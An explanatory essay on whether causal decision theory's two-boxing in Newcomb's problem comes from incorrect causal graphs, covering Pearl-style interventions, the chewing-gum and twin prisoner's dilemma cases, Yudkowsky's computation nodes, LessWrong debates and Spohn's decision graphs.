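# Is causal decision theory defined by incorrect causal graphs?

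## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and two kinds of expected utility

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. The two rules agree in most situations because an act is usually evidence for exactly the things it helps to cause. For example, revising for an exam improves a student's chance of passing and is also evidence that she will pass.

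CDT and EDT can recommend different acts when an act correlates with something it does not cause. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. Agents who follow CDT nearly always leave with a thousand dollars, while those who follow EDT nearly always leave with a million. Some writers blame this on a mistake in the causal graph, a diagram of what influences what that can be used to compute CDT's answer. Others think the graph is correct and the CDT agent chose well despite leaving with less money.

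### Newcomb's problem

In the version of Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. Before going away, she put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

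| | Box B full (one-boxing predicted) | Box B empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is $1,000 larger. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better in every possible state of the world. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with an imaginary friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice will pay more. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full, so the agent knows what she would advise without seeing the signal, and even if there is no such friend.

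The argument for one-boxing relies only on past results. Nearly everyone who took one box got $1 million, and nearly everyone who took both got $1,000. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor set out to reward irrational people, and that those who found box B empty could not have got the million whichever choice they made.

Dominance reasoning requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts, and CDT and EDT disagree about what kind of independence is needed. A student might reason that revision is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not revise. The argument fails because revising affects whether she passes. CDT requires only that the act have no causal influence on the state. Newcomb's table meets this condition, since nothing the agent does now will move money in or out of box B, so two-boxing wins. EDT requires the probability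 of the state to be the same whichever act one supposes. Newcomb's table fails this condition, as the student's does, because a full box is very likely given one-boxing and very unlikely given two-boxing.

### Graphs and interventions

Calculating with this distinction requires a way to write down causal structure, usually a directed acyclic graph. This is a set of variables with arrows between some of them, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The variables reachable from X by following arrows are its descendants.

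Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, introduces the method, which he takes from Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, with a slippery pavement. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. Probability theory alone allows anyone to write the joint probability of five variables as a chain of five factors, in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones. The graph makes a stronger claim, one that observation could refute, namely that each factor needs only the variable's parents:

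P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

In general, with pa(xᵢ) for the values of the parents of Xᵢ:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | pa(xᵢ))

A graph together with probabilities that factorise in this way is a Bayesian network. The factorisation is equivalent to the *Markov condition*, which requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For instance, slipperiness correlates with the season, but someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from the season. Wetness *screens off* the season from slipperiness, meaning that the two correlated variables become independent when we condition on wetness. The season likewise screens off rain from the sprinkler, which correlate only because both depend on the season.

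A graph that leaves out a common influence will usually break the Markov condition. Yudkowsky imagines someone who rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one in a sealed envelope to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls a second die and adds the number in the envelope. If a graph includes only the local roll and the local sum at each place, it has two disconnected halves, and the Markov condition implies that the two sums are independent. But the sums are correlated, even if no signal passes between the planets. A sum of 10 in Mongolia, for example, means that the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune is at least 5. Adding a variable for the number in the envelopes, with an arrow to each sum, corrects the graph.

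None of this makes the arrows in a Bayesian network causal. Rain and wet pavements would correlate if rain caused wetness, if wetness caused rain, or if some third thing caused both, and a Bayesian network can be drawn for each case. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make this point with Newcomb's problem in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Their first graph of the problem has an arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction. The graph works as a Bayesian network because it captures the correlation, but they do not treat the arrow as causal. They note that reversing it would not help, because changing the prediction would not change the decision either.

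A *causal graph* has to meet a higher standard. Its arrows stand for direct causal influence, so that one can also read off what would happen if somebody reached in and changed something. A walker who finds the pavement wet should think it more likely that it has rained. A walker who has just emptied a bucket over the pavement should not. Pearl writes the bucket as do(wet), and calculates its consequences by surgery on the graph: cut every arrow into the variable, fix its value, and leave the rest alone. In the formula, the factor for wetness drops out:

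P(season, rain, sprinkler, slippery | do(wet)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(slippery | wet)

The pavement becomes more slippery, while the probabilities of rain, sprinkler and season don't change. In general, P(v | do(X = x)) is the product of the factors for every variable except X, with X held at x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the randomised drug trial as the practical counterpart of such an intervention. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug, but in the trial a coin flip decides, so the arrows from education and health insurance to taking the drug are removed.

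### The standard graph and the two formulas

In Newcomb's problem the act and the prediction correlate strongly, and the prediction comes first. The usual causal graph explains the correlation by a common cause. Yudkowsky gives it clock times. At 7 a.m. the predictor examines the agent's state of mind, makes her prediction and fills box B accordingly, and at 8 a.m. the agent chooses. So there is an arrow from the agent's earlier state to the act, and another from the earlier state to the prediction. An arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. With s for the earlier state, a for the act, p for the prediction, b for the contents of box B and u for the payoff, the graph factorises as:

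P(s, a, p, b, u) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(p | s) × P(b | p) × P(u | a, b)

This is the *standard graph*. It is a physical causal graph, whose variables are ordinary events and whose arrows are ordinary influences. It obeys the Markov condition if the earlier state screens off the act from the prediction, meaning that someone who knew everything relevant about the agent at 7 a.m. would learn nothing more about the prediction by watching the choice at 8.

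The two theories now differ by a single symbol. Writing U(x) for the utility of an outcome x:

EDT: expected utility of a = Σₓ U(x) × P(x | a)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σₓ U(x) × P(x | do(a))

EDT conditions on the act, as one would on any piece of news. The news that the agent one-boxes makes it likely that her earlier state was of the one-boxing sort, which makes it likely that the predictor saw as much and filled the box. Let the predictor be 99% reliable with both kinds of chooser, and let utility be proportional to dollars. Then:

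- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing's evidential value is $979,000 higher than two-boxing's. With the same payoffs, it would still be higher if the predictor were much less reliable, as long as her reliability exceeded 50.05%.

CDT intervenes on the act instead. The surgery cuts the arrow from the earlier state to the act, and the factor P(a | s) disappears from the product. What remains for the contents of box B is:

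P(full | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(full | s) = P(full)

The act has dropped out of the right-hand side. Call the probability of a full box q. It is the same number whichever act one supposes, and the sums are short:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. An agent who thinks the box as likely full as empty compares $500,000 with $501,000. An agent who is certain that she will two-box, and has drawn the obvious conclusion about the predictor, sets q at 0.01 and compares $10,000 with $11,000. She can see that she is probably about to walk away with very little, and the comparison still favours taking both boxes. (The philosophers who first formulated CDT did so without graphs, using conditionals about what would happen if one acted, or hypotheses about what depends on one's acts,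 and they arrived at the same answer here.)

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the probabilities in the CDT formula. The experimenter finds agents sufficiently like the decision-maker who face the same problem, assigns each of them an act at random, and records what they receive. Whoever assigns the acts must be outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment and filled the boxes to match. Box B will then be full equally often for agents told to take one box and agents told to take two, as the surgery implies. An ordinary choice may not be like such an assignment, since the predictor did foresee it.

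### Chewing gum and twins

Many people would side with EDT and take the million dollars if Newcomb's problem were the only case to consider. The standard reason to hesitate is the chewing-gum problem. In Yudkowsky's version, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then finds that a gene, CGTA, makes people both more prone to abscesses and more likely to chew gum. Chewing gum itself lowers the risk of dying from an abscess. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8% of chewers do, compared with 11% of non-chewers.

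The causal graph has an arrow from the gene to chewing, one from the gene to abscesses, and one from chewing to abscesses. CDT cuts the arrow from gene to chewing. The agent's probability of carrying the gene therefore stays as it was, and since gum helps carriers and non-carriers alike, CDT's advice is to chew. EDT lets the choice count as evidence about the gene, and its advice, at first sight, is to abstain. Yudkowsky's death rates do not settle how strong that evidence is, but one can fill in the gap. Suppose that half the population carries the gene, and that 90% of carriers chew while only 10% of the others do. The chance of a fatal abscess is then:

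| | Chew | Do not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act (EDT) | 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% | 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% |
| Intervening on the act (CDT) | 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55.0% |

Both rows use the same death rates and differ only in the weights on the gene. Almost everyone finds CDT's answer the sensible one here, because abstaining means giving up a real protection to avoid a piece of bad news. Philosophers more often tell the story with a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and Yudkowsky and Soares use that version. Yudkowsky chose gum for the other version because smoking does cause cancer, and readers find that hard to ignore.

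The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT against this objection with the *tickle defence*. If the gene works by giving people a craving for gum, the agent can notice whether she has the craving. That observation screens off her choice from the gene, so chewing gives her no further evidence about the gene and EDT permits it. The defence depends on the agent being able to observe her own motives. Eells extended it to agents who cannot, and concluded that EDT would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well, so it would lose its appeal to people who favoured it for winning the million dollars.

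The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with another player. Two agents in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. MacDermott and colleagues specify that the two agents run identical source code, that each knows this, and that neither can find out what the code will do except by deciding.

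Physically, the code is a common cause of the two acts, and neither act influences the other. Under CDT, the probability that the twin cooperates is again some fixed q. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent defects. The twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000. Under EDT, the agent's own cooperation is overwhelming evidence that the twin cooperates, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. The payoff table is identical to Newcomb's, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "box B is full". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, David Lewis and, separately, Allan Gibbard and William Harper had pointed out by 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each player.

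### The missing arrow

Many people want to take one box, cooperate with the twin and chew the gum. Neither formula, applied straightforwardly, recommends all three. CDT recommends only chewing the gum, while EDT recommends only one-boxing and cooperating. Nozick saw this difficulty at the outset and asked one-boxers what difference between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases could justify following dominance in one but not the other. Gibbard and Harper thought there was none. The graphs above support them to the extent that, in each, something in the past influences both the agent's act and the thing she cares about, and CDT's surgery removes its influence on the act. Several writers propose adding an arrow from the choice to the prediction, or an arrow into both from a variable for the computation that produces them, but nobody proposes an arrow from chewing gum to the gene.

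With such an arrow in place, an intervention could change the probability that box B is full, and the argument that q is the same for both acts would fail. CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on leaving the arrow out. The omission may be correct, because choices at 8 a.m. do not influence what a predictor did at 7. It may be an error, because the graph fails to represent how the prediction depends on the choice, in which case an agent could follow CDT faithfully and take one box. Or omitting such arrows may be part of what makes a theory *causal* decision theory, in which case adding them replaces CDT with a different theory rather than correcting it.

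## The case that causal decision theory uses the wrong graph

In a 2012 comment on *Decision Theories*, an introductory post on the online forum LessWrong, a reader wrote that CDT "is defined by the fact that it has incorrect causal graphs" and that it would no longer be CDT if given correct ones. Members of the forum had by then spent about three years working on rivals to CDT. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the start of LessWrong to February 2009, and Wei Dai's first post on what became updateless decision theory to August of that year. Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory (TDT) followed in 2010. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation that produces her act, and in Newcomb's problem she takes one box.

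The comment's writer holds that the usual graphs are wrong and that this error is what makes the theory CDT. The writer also holds that CDT and TDT coincide for anyone who uses Bayesian networks and defines causality in a "technical Markovian way" (an ambiguous phrase), and that academics adopted the faulty version as their default without noticing the fault. One can accept some of these claims and reject others, but if the usual graphs are right, the other claims lose most of their interest. The comment offers no argument that the graphs are wrong, but Yudkowsky's paper does.

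### A definition or a mistake?

The claim about CDT's definition is too strong if taken literally, because CDT's formula contains do(a) but doesn't specify where the graph comes from. Everyone agrees that the gene graph is correct for deciding whether to chew gum, and someone who uses it to decide is clearly following CDT. The commenter more plausibly means that CDT allows only graphs whose variables are physical events, and that this restriction produces a wrong graph in Newcomb's problem.

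*Decision Theories*, the post above the comment, also defines CDT by a restriction: a CDT agent assumes that her decision is independent of other agents' simultaneous decisions, so theirs would stay the same whatever she decided. The post's author first derived this from the rule that causes come before their effects. A reader objected that it doesn't follow, because identical twins can make correlated decisions through their shared genes, without any backward causation. The author agreed, dropped the derivation and kept independence as a separate assumption. Another reader complained that neither CDT nor EDT has any notion of "other agents", since the two theories already disagree about a lone smoker with a lesion. That seems right, because CDT's surgery cuts the act off from a gene in the same way as it cuts it off from a twin.

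The comment about incorrect graphs was itself an answer to someone who thought that a CDT agent with strong enough powers of reasoning would take one box. This person's argument uses no unusual graph. The predictor is always right, so the agent may suppose that she works by running a full simulation of whoever is choosing. The simulated chooser and the real one have identical experiences, and the agent can't tell which of them she is. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real chooser to end up with as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is ahead by:

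0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The post's author accepted this only for cases where the predictor works by simulation, the agent thinks she might be the simulated copy, and she cares about what the other copy receives. An agent who wants only pleasant experiences in her own future gains nothing by filling a box for somebody else, so she goes back to taking both boxes.

Another participant rejected the argument outright, arguing that an agent who takes one box either isn't a CDT agent or isn't playing Newcomb's problem. This makes two-boxing part of the meaning of "CDT", which seems a poor way to use the term. The agent in the simulation argument counts only ordinary causal effects, since a simulated choice happens before the box is filled and causes it to be filled. One could reasonably say that an agent who might be a simulation faces a different problem from Newcomb's, but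 she doesn't seem to do anything that CDT forbids.

So "CDT" can mean a rule for choosing, that rule together with a restriction on graphs, or even a verdict on one famous problem. The commenter switches between these meanings. In the same comment, they admit they used to be annoyed that people stipulated two-boxing for CDT, when CDT "with a good enough world model should clearly one-box". In that sense CDT could have a correct graph, but in the sense used a few lines earlier it could not. The choice of meaning matters little to the charge of error, because either way someone still has to show that the standard graph is wrong.

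### The academic default

Critics often complain that academics treat CDT as the default. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a blog post, calls it the academic standard and adds that economics, statistics and philosophy all assume that rational agents use it, or even define rationality that way. *Newcomb's Problem*, another LessWrong post, reports from the PhilPapers Survey, a poll of philosophers, that 61% of respondents who specialised in decision theory would take both boxes, which is CDT's answer, while 26% would take one and the rest were undecided.

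The further claim that academics never noticed their graphs were wrong assumes that the graphs are wrong, which is the point in dispute. People who have considered an alternative and rejected it haven't overlooked it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, an academic referee explains why a paper on functional decision theory, TDT's successor, has had a hard time gaining traction in philosophy, and separately argues that its account of rational choice is mistaken. The referee had recommended major revisions, and the journal's editors turned the paper down. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had also challenged the standard graph in the academic literature, so not all the criticism came from outside. We can't tell from a poll or a journal's rejection whether the 61% have made a mistake about the graph.

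### The number in the envelopes

Yudkowsky's case of the sealed envelopes gives an example of a causal graph with an error that anyone can check. Each of the two sums is a local die roll plus the same number hidden in the envelopes. A graph that leaves out the hidden number wrongly shows the sums as unconnected.

How likely is it that the sum in Mongolia is 10 and the sum on Neptune is 4? There are 36 equally likely combinations of a roll and a hidden number. Three of them add up to 10 and three add up to 4, so each sum has a probability of 1/12. With no connection between the two halves of the graph, the probabilities multiply:

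P(Mongolia = 10, Neptune = 4) = 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144

The true probability is 0, since a sum of 10 in Mongolia rules out a sum below 5 on Neptune. The graph also underestimates the probability that both sums are 10, giving 1/144 instead of 1/72.

To find the fault, Yudkowsky rewrites the graph as a set of equations. Each variable becomes a fixed function of its parents and of an *error term*, which stands for everything else that influences it:

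Mongolia's sum = Mongolia's roll + u₁

Neptune's sum = Neptune's roll + u₂

The error terms u₁ and u₂ are just the numbers in the envelopes, and the name doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. In this form the Markov condition requires the error terms to be independent, so that P(u₁, u₂) = P(u₁) × P(u₂), but u₁ and u₂ are the same number. The spurious 1/144 comes entirely from cases in which the two envelopes contain different numbers. Nine such pairs of hidden numbers would give the required sums, each with exactly one pair of rolls, and 9 out of 1,296 is 1/144.

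There are two ways to fix the graph. One is to draw a dashed line between the sums to show that their error terms are correlated. Yudkowsky points out that the simple product formula then no longer applies, so the graph alone doesn't give a probability for each outcome. The other way is to add the hidden number as a variable, as before. Whatever that number is, at least one of the two sums in the question is impossible, so the graph gives the right answer of 0.

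Yudkowsky, following Pearl, holds that a good explanation requires the second repair. If two people in distant places flipped coins and their results matched a thousand times in a row, no one would accept the correlation as unexplained. They would look for an influence of one coin on the other, or for something that influenced both. A causal graph that leaves such a correlation unexplained is incomplete.

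### Two calculators

The next example replaces the dice with two calculators, again in Mongolia and on Neptune, that are about to work out 678 × 987 and display the result at the same moment. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and are satisfied that each will multiply correctly. You haven't worked out the answer yourself, but a reliable source has told you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely.

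What should you expect to see on the two screens? The calculators came from the same factory, and a physical causal graph would explain their similarity by an arrow from the factory to each machine, with a further arrow from each machine to its display. But you already know the state of both machines in full. Once you condition on it, this graph makes the two displays independent, and your uncertainty about each has to be spread over all four combinations:

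| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Physical graph, given both machines' states | What you should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669,168 | 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
| 669,186 | 669,168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | 25% | 0% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show that the physical graph's probabilities lead to bad decisions. You wouldn't pay even 10 cents for a ticket worth $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168, though on the physical graph it would be worth $25. You would pay $2 for a ticket worth $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168, because one of the two has to happen. On the physical graph, that ticket has a 75% chance of paying and an expected value of about $1.58, so you would turn down a certain profit of 10 cents.

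In the envelope case, the graph was missing something physical, and adding it removed the correlation. Here there's nothing physical left to add, because you have looked at every transistor. But you still don't know the result of the multiplication, although it follows from what you know, and this affects your expectations about both screens. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result, called a *computation node*, with an arrow to each display. Given its value, your remaining doubts about the screens, such as whether stray radiation will hit a circuit, are independent again. If you do the multiplication on a third calculator and get 669,186, you also know what to expect in Mongolia and on Neptune, although your calculator influences neither.

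Yudkowsky argues that a piece of arithmetic can be given a probability. Some statisticians would say that the product of 678 and 987 is fixed, so it makes no sense to call it 50% likely to be anything. Yudkowsky responds with a choice of gambles. In one, somebody shoots you if the product is 669,186. In the other, somebody shoots you unless a fair coin comes up heads four times in a row. A sensible person who had no time to multiply would take the first gamble, with a one-half chance of death, over the second, with a fifteen-sixteenths chance. Anyone who chooses like this over many such gambles is treating the uncertain product much as she treats an uncertain coin.

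The argument depends on the reasoner not knowing every logical consequence of her beliefs. An agent who did would look at the transistors and know what the screens were going to show. She would have no uncertainty left to be correlated, so the physical graph would be enough for her. Yudkowsky accepts this, and describes probabilities for computations as a way of managing without such omniscience. He also warns against taking the new arrows too literally. He claims that uncertainty about a computation behaves *like* uncertainty about a common cause, in that the same rules of dependence and screening off apply to it, but he doesn't think that the number 669,186 physically lights up a screen.

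### From calculators to choosers

Yudkowsky applies this to Newcomb's problem by imagining Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings and run the copy through the experiment, in which a recording announces that the money either is already in box B or isn't. They fill box B if the copy takes one box and leave it empty if the copy takes both. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and makes his own choice.

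Andy's choice at 8 a.m. has no influence on the copy, so CDT's usual argument for two-boxing still applies. But Andy and the copy are now like the two calculators. An observer who knew Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. but lacked the computing power to run it forward would be unsure what he was going to do, yet sure that he and the copy would do the same thing. Conditional on that state, however, the standard graph makes the two choices independent. To represent her beliefs correctly, the graph needs a node for the output of Andy's decision process, with arrows to his act and the copy's. Yudkowsky's rule is to add such a node whenever one computation has more than one physical instance.

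An ordinary predictor doesn't run an exact copy. Yudkowsky replies that a shorter computation can often give the result of a long one, as when the schoolboy Gauss is supposed to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If two computations provably give the same output, a single node can stand for both. If the predictor is only very reliable, he draws an arrow from the node for Andy's decision to the prediction and attaches a probability of error, which he admits is somewhat ad hoc.

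Some of TDT's sympathisers also had doubts about the new nodes. Another LessWrong commenter thought that the causal graph was the only difference between CDT and TDT, but called TDT's graph "semi-correct", because ordinary Bayesian updating on computation nodes seemed unlikely to work in general. Yudkowsky concedes part of the point. He thinks Bayesian networks are good at representing chains of causes but poorly suited to chains of proof. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, someone who learns A is usually still unsure about D, but if each *implies* the next, someone who knows A can already prove D.

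Yudkowsky uses the new graph to make two accusations against a causal decision theorist he calls Bob. Bob has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. Whenever he sees a player take only box B, he expects it to contain a million dollars, and it does. When his own turn comes, he removes the arrows into his act from the graph, treats the contents of box B as unrelated to his act, and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has replaced a graph that had worked a thousand times with one that fits the evidence worse, only because Bob is now the player.

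I don't think this accusation succeeds as it stands.

Surgery always replaces the graph that fits past observations. Even if the walker with the bucket has found on a thousand mornings that a wet pavement meant rain, she is right to ignore that record when she has wetted the pavement herself. TDT also performs surgery, but on a different node, so if Bob has made a mistake, it must be in his choice of node.

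The other accusation is harder to answer. To work out what he would get by taking one box, Bob has to consider a case in which he takes one box and the predictor's copy of him takes both. But he knows that he and the copy run the same computation, so he is imagining that one computation has two different results, as if 678 × 987 came to one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune. People can reason sensibly about impossible things when they don't know that they are impossible, as mathematicians did about the failure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved the theorem. Bob, however, already knows that the case he is considering is impossible. Defenders of the standard graph reply that supposing a different act is not the same as believing that he will perform it, and that the supposition should hold fixed whatever the act doesn't cause.

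### When the standard graph fails

None of this shows that the standard graph makes the same mistake as the careless dice graph, which left out the common cause. The standard graph includes a common cause, the agent's earlier state, and Yudkowsky himself says that such a graph can account for all the dependences in the record of past games.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that half of all players are disposed to take one box and half to take both, that everyone acts on their disposition, and that the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. The standard graph then implies that 49.5% of games have a one-boxer and a full box, 49.5% have a two-boxer and an empty box, and the remaining 1% are the predictor's errors, split evenly between one-boxers and two-boxers. An observer would find those frequencies. A graph with no earlier state, in which the act and the prediction were unconnected,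 would imply 25% for each of the four combinations, and a few dozen games would be enough to refute it.

It also doesn't matter if people sometimes fail to act on their dispositions. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, a blog post on error terms in decision theory, describes a version in which random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles can also make her take one box. The fluctuations weaken the link between disposition and act. But the predictor can't foresee them, so they are independent of whatever causes the predictor's errors, and the Markov condition still holds.

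The standard graph gives the wrong probabilities when a reasoner knows the earlier state but can't tell what it will lead to. Suppose she has the complete description of Andy at 7 a.m. and gives each choice a probability of 1/2. The graph treats Andy's choice and his copy's as independent given that description, so it implies a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that both take one box, and 1/2 that they disagree. But she knows they can't disagree if the machines work, so she ought to give a probability of 1/2 to both taking one box.

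Whether the standard graph obeys the Markov condition therefore depends on what "the agent's earlier state" means. If its possible values are "disposed to take one box" and "disposed to take both", learning the value tells a reasoner what to expect from the act and the prediction, and no correlation between them remains. If its values are descriptions of neurons or lines of code, a reasoner with limited computing power can know the value and still be uncertain about the act and the prediction. A reasoner who could compute what the code does would find no violation under either description.

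This makes the charge of error much narrower than the 2012 comment suggests. Most people who imagine themselves in Newcomb's problem don't have a complete description of their own brains, and a node for their disposition is enough for their forecasts. The twin prisoner's dilemma is a better case for the critics. A twin who can read the source code they share, but can find out what it will do only by deciding, knows the common cause completely but not its output. A graph with only arrows from the code to the two acts misrepresents her beliefs. If she thinks cooperation and defection are equally likely, the graph implies a 50% chance that she and her twin will act differently. It fails the same test as the careless dice graph, and adding a computation node would fix it.

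A dashed line between the two acts would also record that her uncertainty about one is tied to her uncertainty about the other, without adding a variable that stands for a piece of mathematics. The product formula would no longer apply, which is a loss to anyone who wants to calculate with the graph. But she doesn't have to regard the computation as something like a cause just because independence fails.

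It also doesn't determine which variable she should intervene on. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes agents who imagine setting a physical node for their own "innards", with arrows to their act and to the predictor's scan of their brain. These agents take one box because they reason that one-boxing innards would have led the predictor to put the million dollars in the box. Their graph needs no computation node and is essentially the standard one, with the earlier state renamed. The same post contrasts them with agents who set the output of an abstract computation, as TDT requires.

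An agent can also do the opposite, adding the computation node to her graph, so that all her forecasts are right, but still intervening on her own act. The intervention cuts the arrow from the computation to her act and leaves the probability of the computation's output unchanged. She therefore calculates that her twin is equally likely to cooperate whatever she does, and she defects. Yudkowsky presents his diagrams first as an account of what one should believe, and says that accepting them doesn't commit anyone to choosing as TDT recommends.

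## The view that causal decision theory one-boxes once its graph is right

If an agent can follow CDT's rule and still choose which node to set, two-boxing may come from a fault in the model rather than in the rule. Several writers have concluded that it does. They take one box but still call their theory CDT and hold that an act's value is the value of its effects.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* writes that CDT "eats a causal diagram and outputs a decision", while EDT needs only a joint probability distribution. On this view, the decision-maker has to turn the story about boxes into a diagram, so bad advice from a bad diagram doesn't count against CDT. The commenter suspects that almost all the confusion about Newcomb's problem comes from asking people for a choice instead of a diagram.

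The commenter's own diagram relies on a predictor who never errs. The choice and the prediction then always match, so the commenter merges them into a single node, with arrows to the contents of box B and to the payoff. Setting this node to "one box" yields $1,000,000, and setting it to "both" yields $1,000.

Another participant objected by imagining a universe in which atoms move deterministically. The predictor recorded the position of every atom a million years ago and calculated forward from there. That arrangement of atoms leads to both the prediction and the agent's choice, by separate routes. To merge everything into one node, the agent would have to count some feature of those atoms as part of herself. The commenter answered that for such a predictor time is just another direction, so an arrow from a later event to an earlier one is no odder than an arrow from east to west. This reply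 comes close to stipulating backward causation, and nobody disputes that an agent who could affect the past should take one box.

Merging the nodes also fails if the predictor is fallible. If she is right 99% of the time, the choice and the prediction differ in one game out of a hundred, so they are separate variables, and the modeller has to decide what connects them. Two-boxers agree that an incorrect graph gives bad advice, but they think the correct graph has no arrow from the choice to the prediction.

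The same discussion contains a repair to CDT that uses more information and leaves the arrows alone. Its subject is a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a rare gene makes people smoke and also makes smoking dangerous for them. Susan mildly prefers to smoke. CDT relies on the rarity of the gene and advises her to go ahead, although if she does smoke she very probably carries it. One participant replied that epidemiologists already have a quantity for such cases, the *effect of treatment on the treated*:

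E[C(s) | s] − E[C(s′) | s]

Here C(s) is the cancer rate if someone makes people smoke, C(s′) is the rate if someone makes them abstain, and the condition s restricts both to people who would have smoked without intervention. These natural smokers are mostly carriers, so the difference between the two rates is large and Susan should abstain. The difference is causal because it compares two interventions on the same people.

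The participant thought that Newcomb's problem, too, calls for a better representation, but this particular repair doesn't lead to one-boxing. Among people who would naturally take one box, a 99% reliable predictor has filled the box 99% of the time, whatever an outsider then makes them do:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

Learning about her own inclinations changes how much money the agent expects. Two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead.

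### Spohn's decision node

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) offers a much more careful argument that causal decision theorists should one-box. Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976. When asked "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?", he gave the usual answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he later came to find that answer self-pitying.

He begins with what he calls a *decision graph*. It has nodes for the agent's possible acts and nodes for everything else that matters, and its arrows are causal. No arrow enters an act, because the agent is about to settle that variable herself and has no use, while deliberating, for a probability that she will settle it one way or the other. For Newcomb's problem the graph is very small:

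act → money ← prediction

This is the standard graph after CDT's surgery, with the earlier state and the box left out. Spohn agrees that anyone who accepts this graph should take both boxes, but he thinks everyone would take one box if it had an arrow from the act to the prediction. He wants to justify such an arrow without supposing that anything affects the past.

To do this he turns to the *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you have formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this, it seems you can't honestly form the intention.

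A decision graph for this puzzle contains the drinking, the scan, the reward and how you feel afterwards. Drinking doesn't influence the scan, so on this graph it is better not to drink. But the graph omits the intention, which is what the scientist pays for. Spohn therefore adds a *decision node*, a variable for the whole state of belief and desire that produces a decision and then causes the act. He complains that most of the literature uses one node for both deciding and acting. He calls the enlarged graph *reflexive* because the agent represents her own deciding as one of the causes in the situation.

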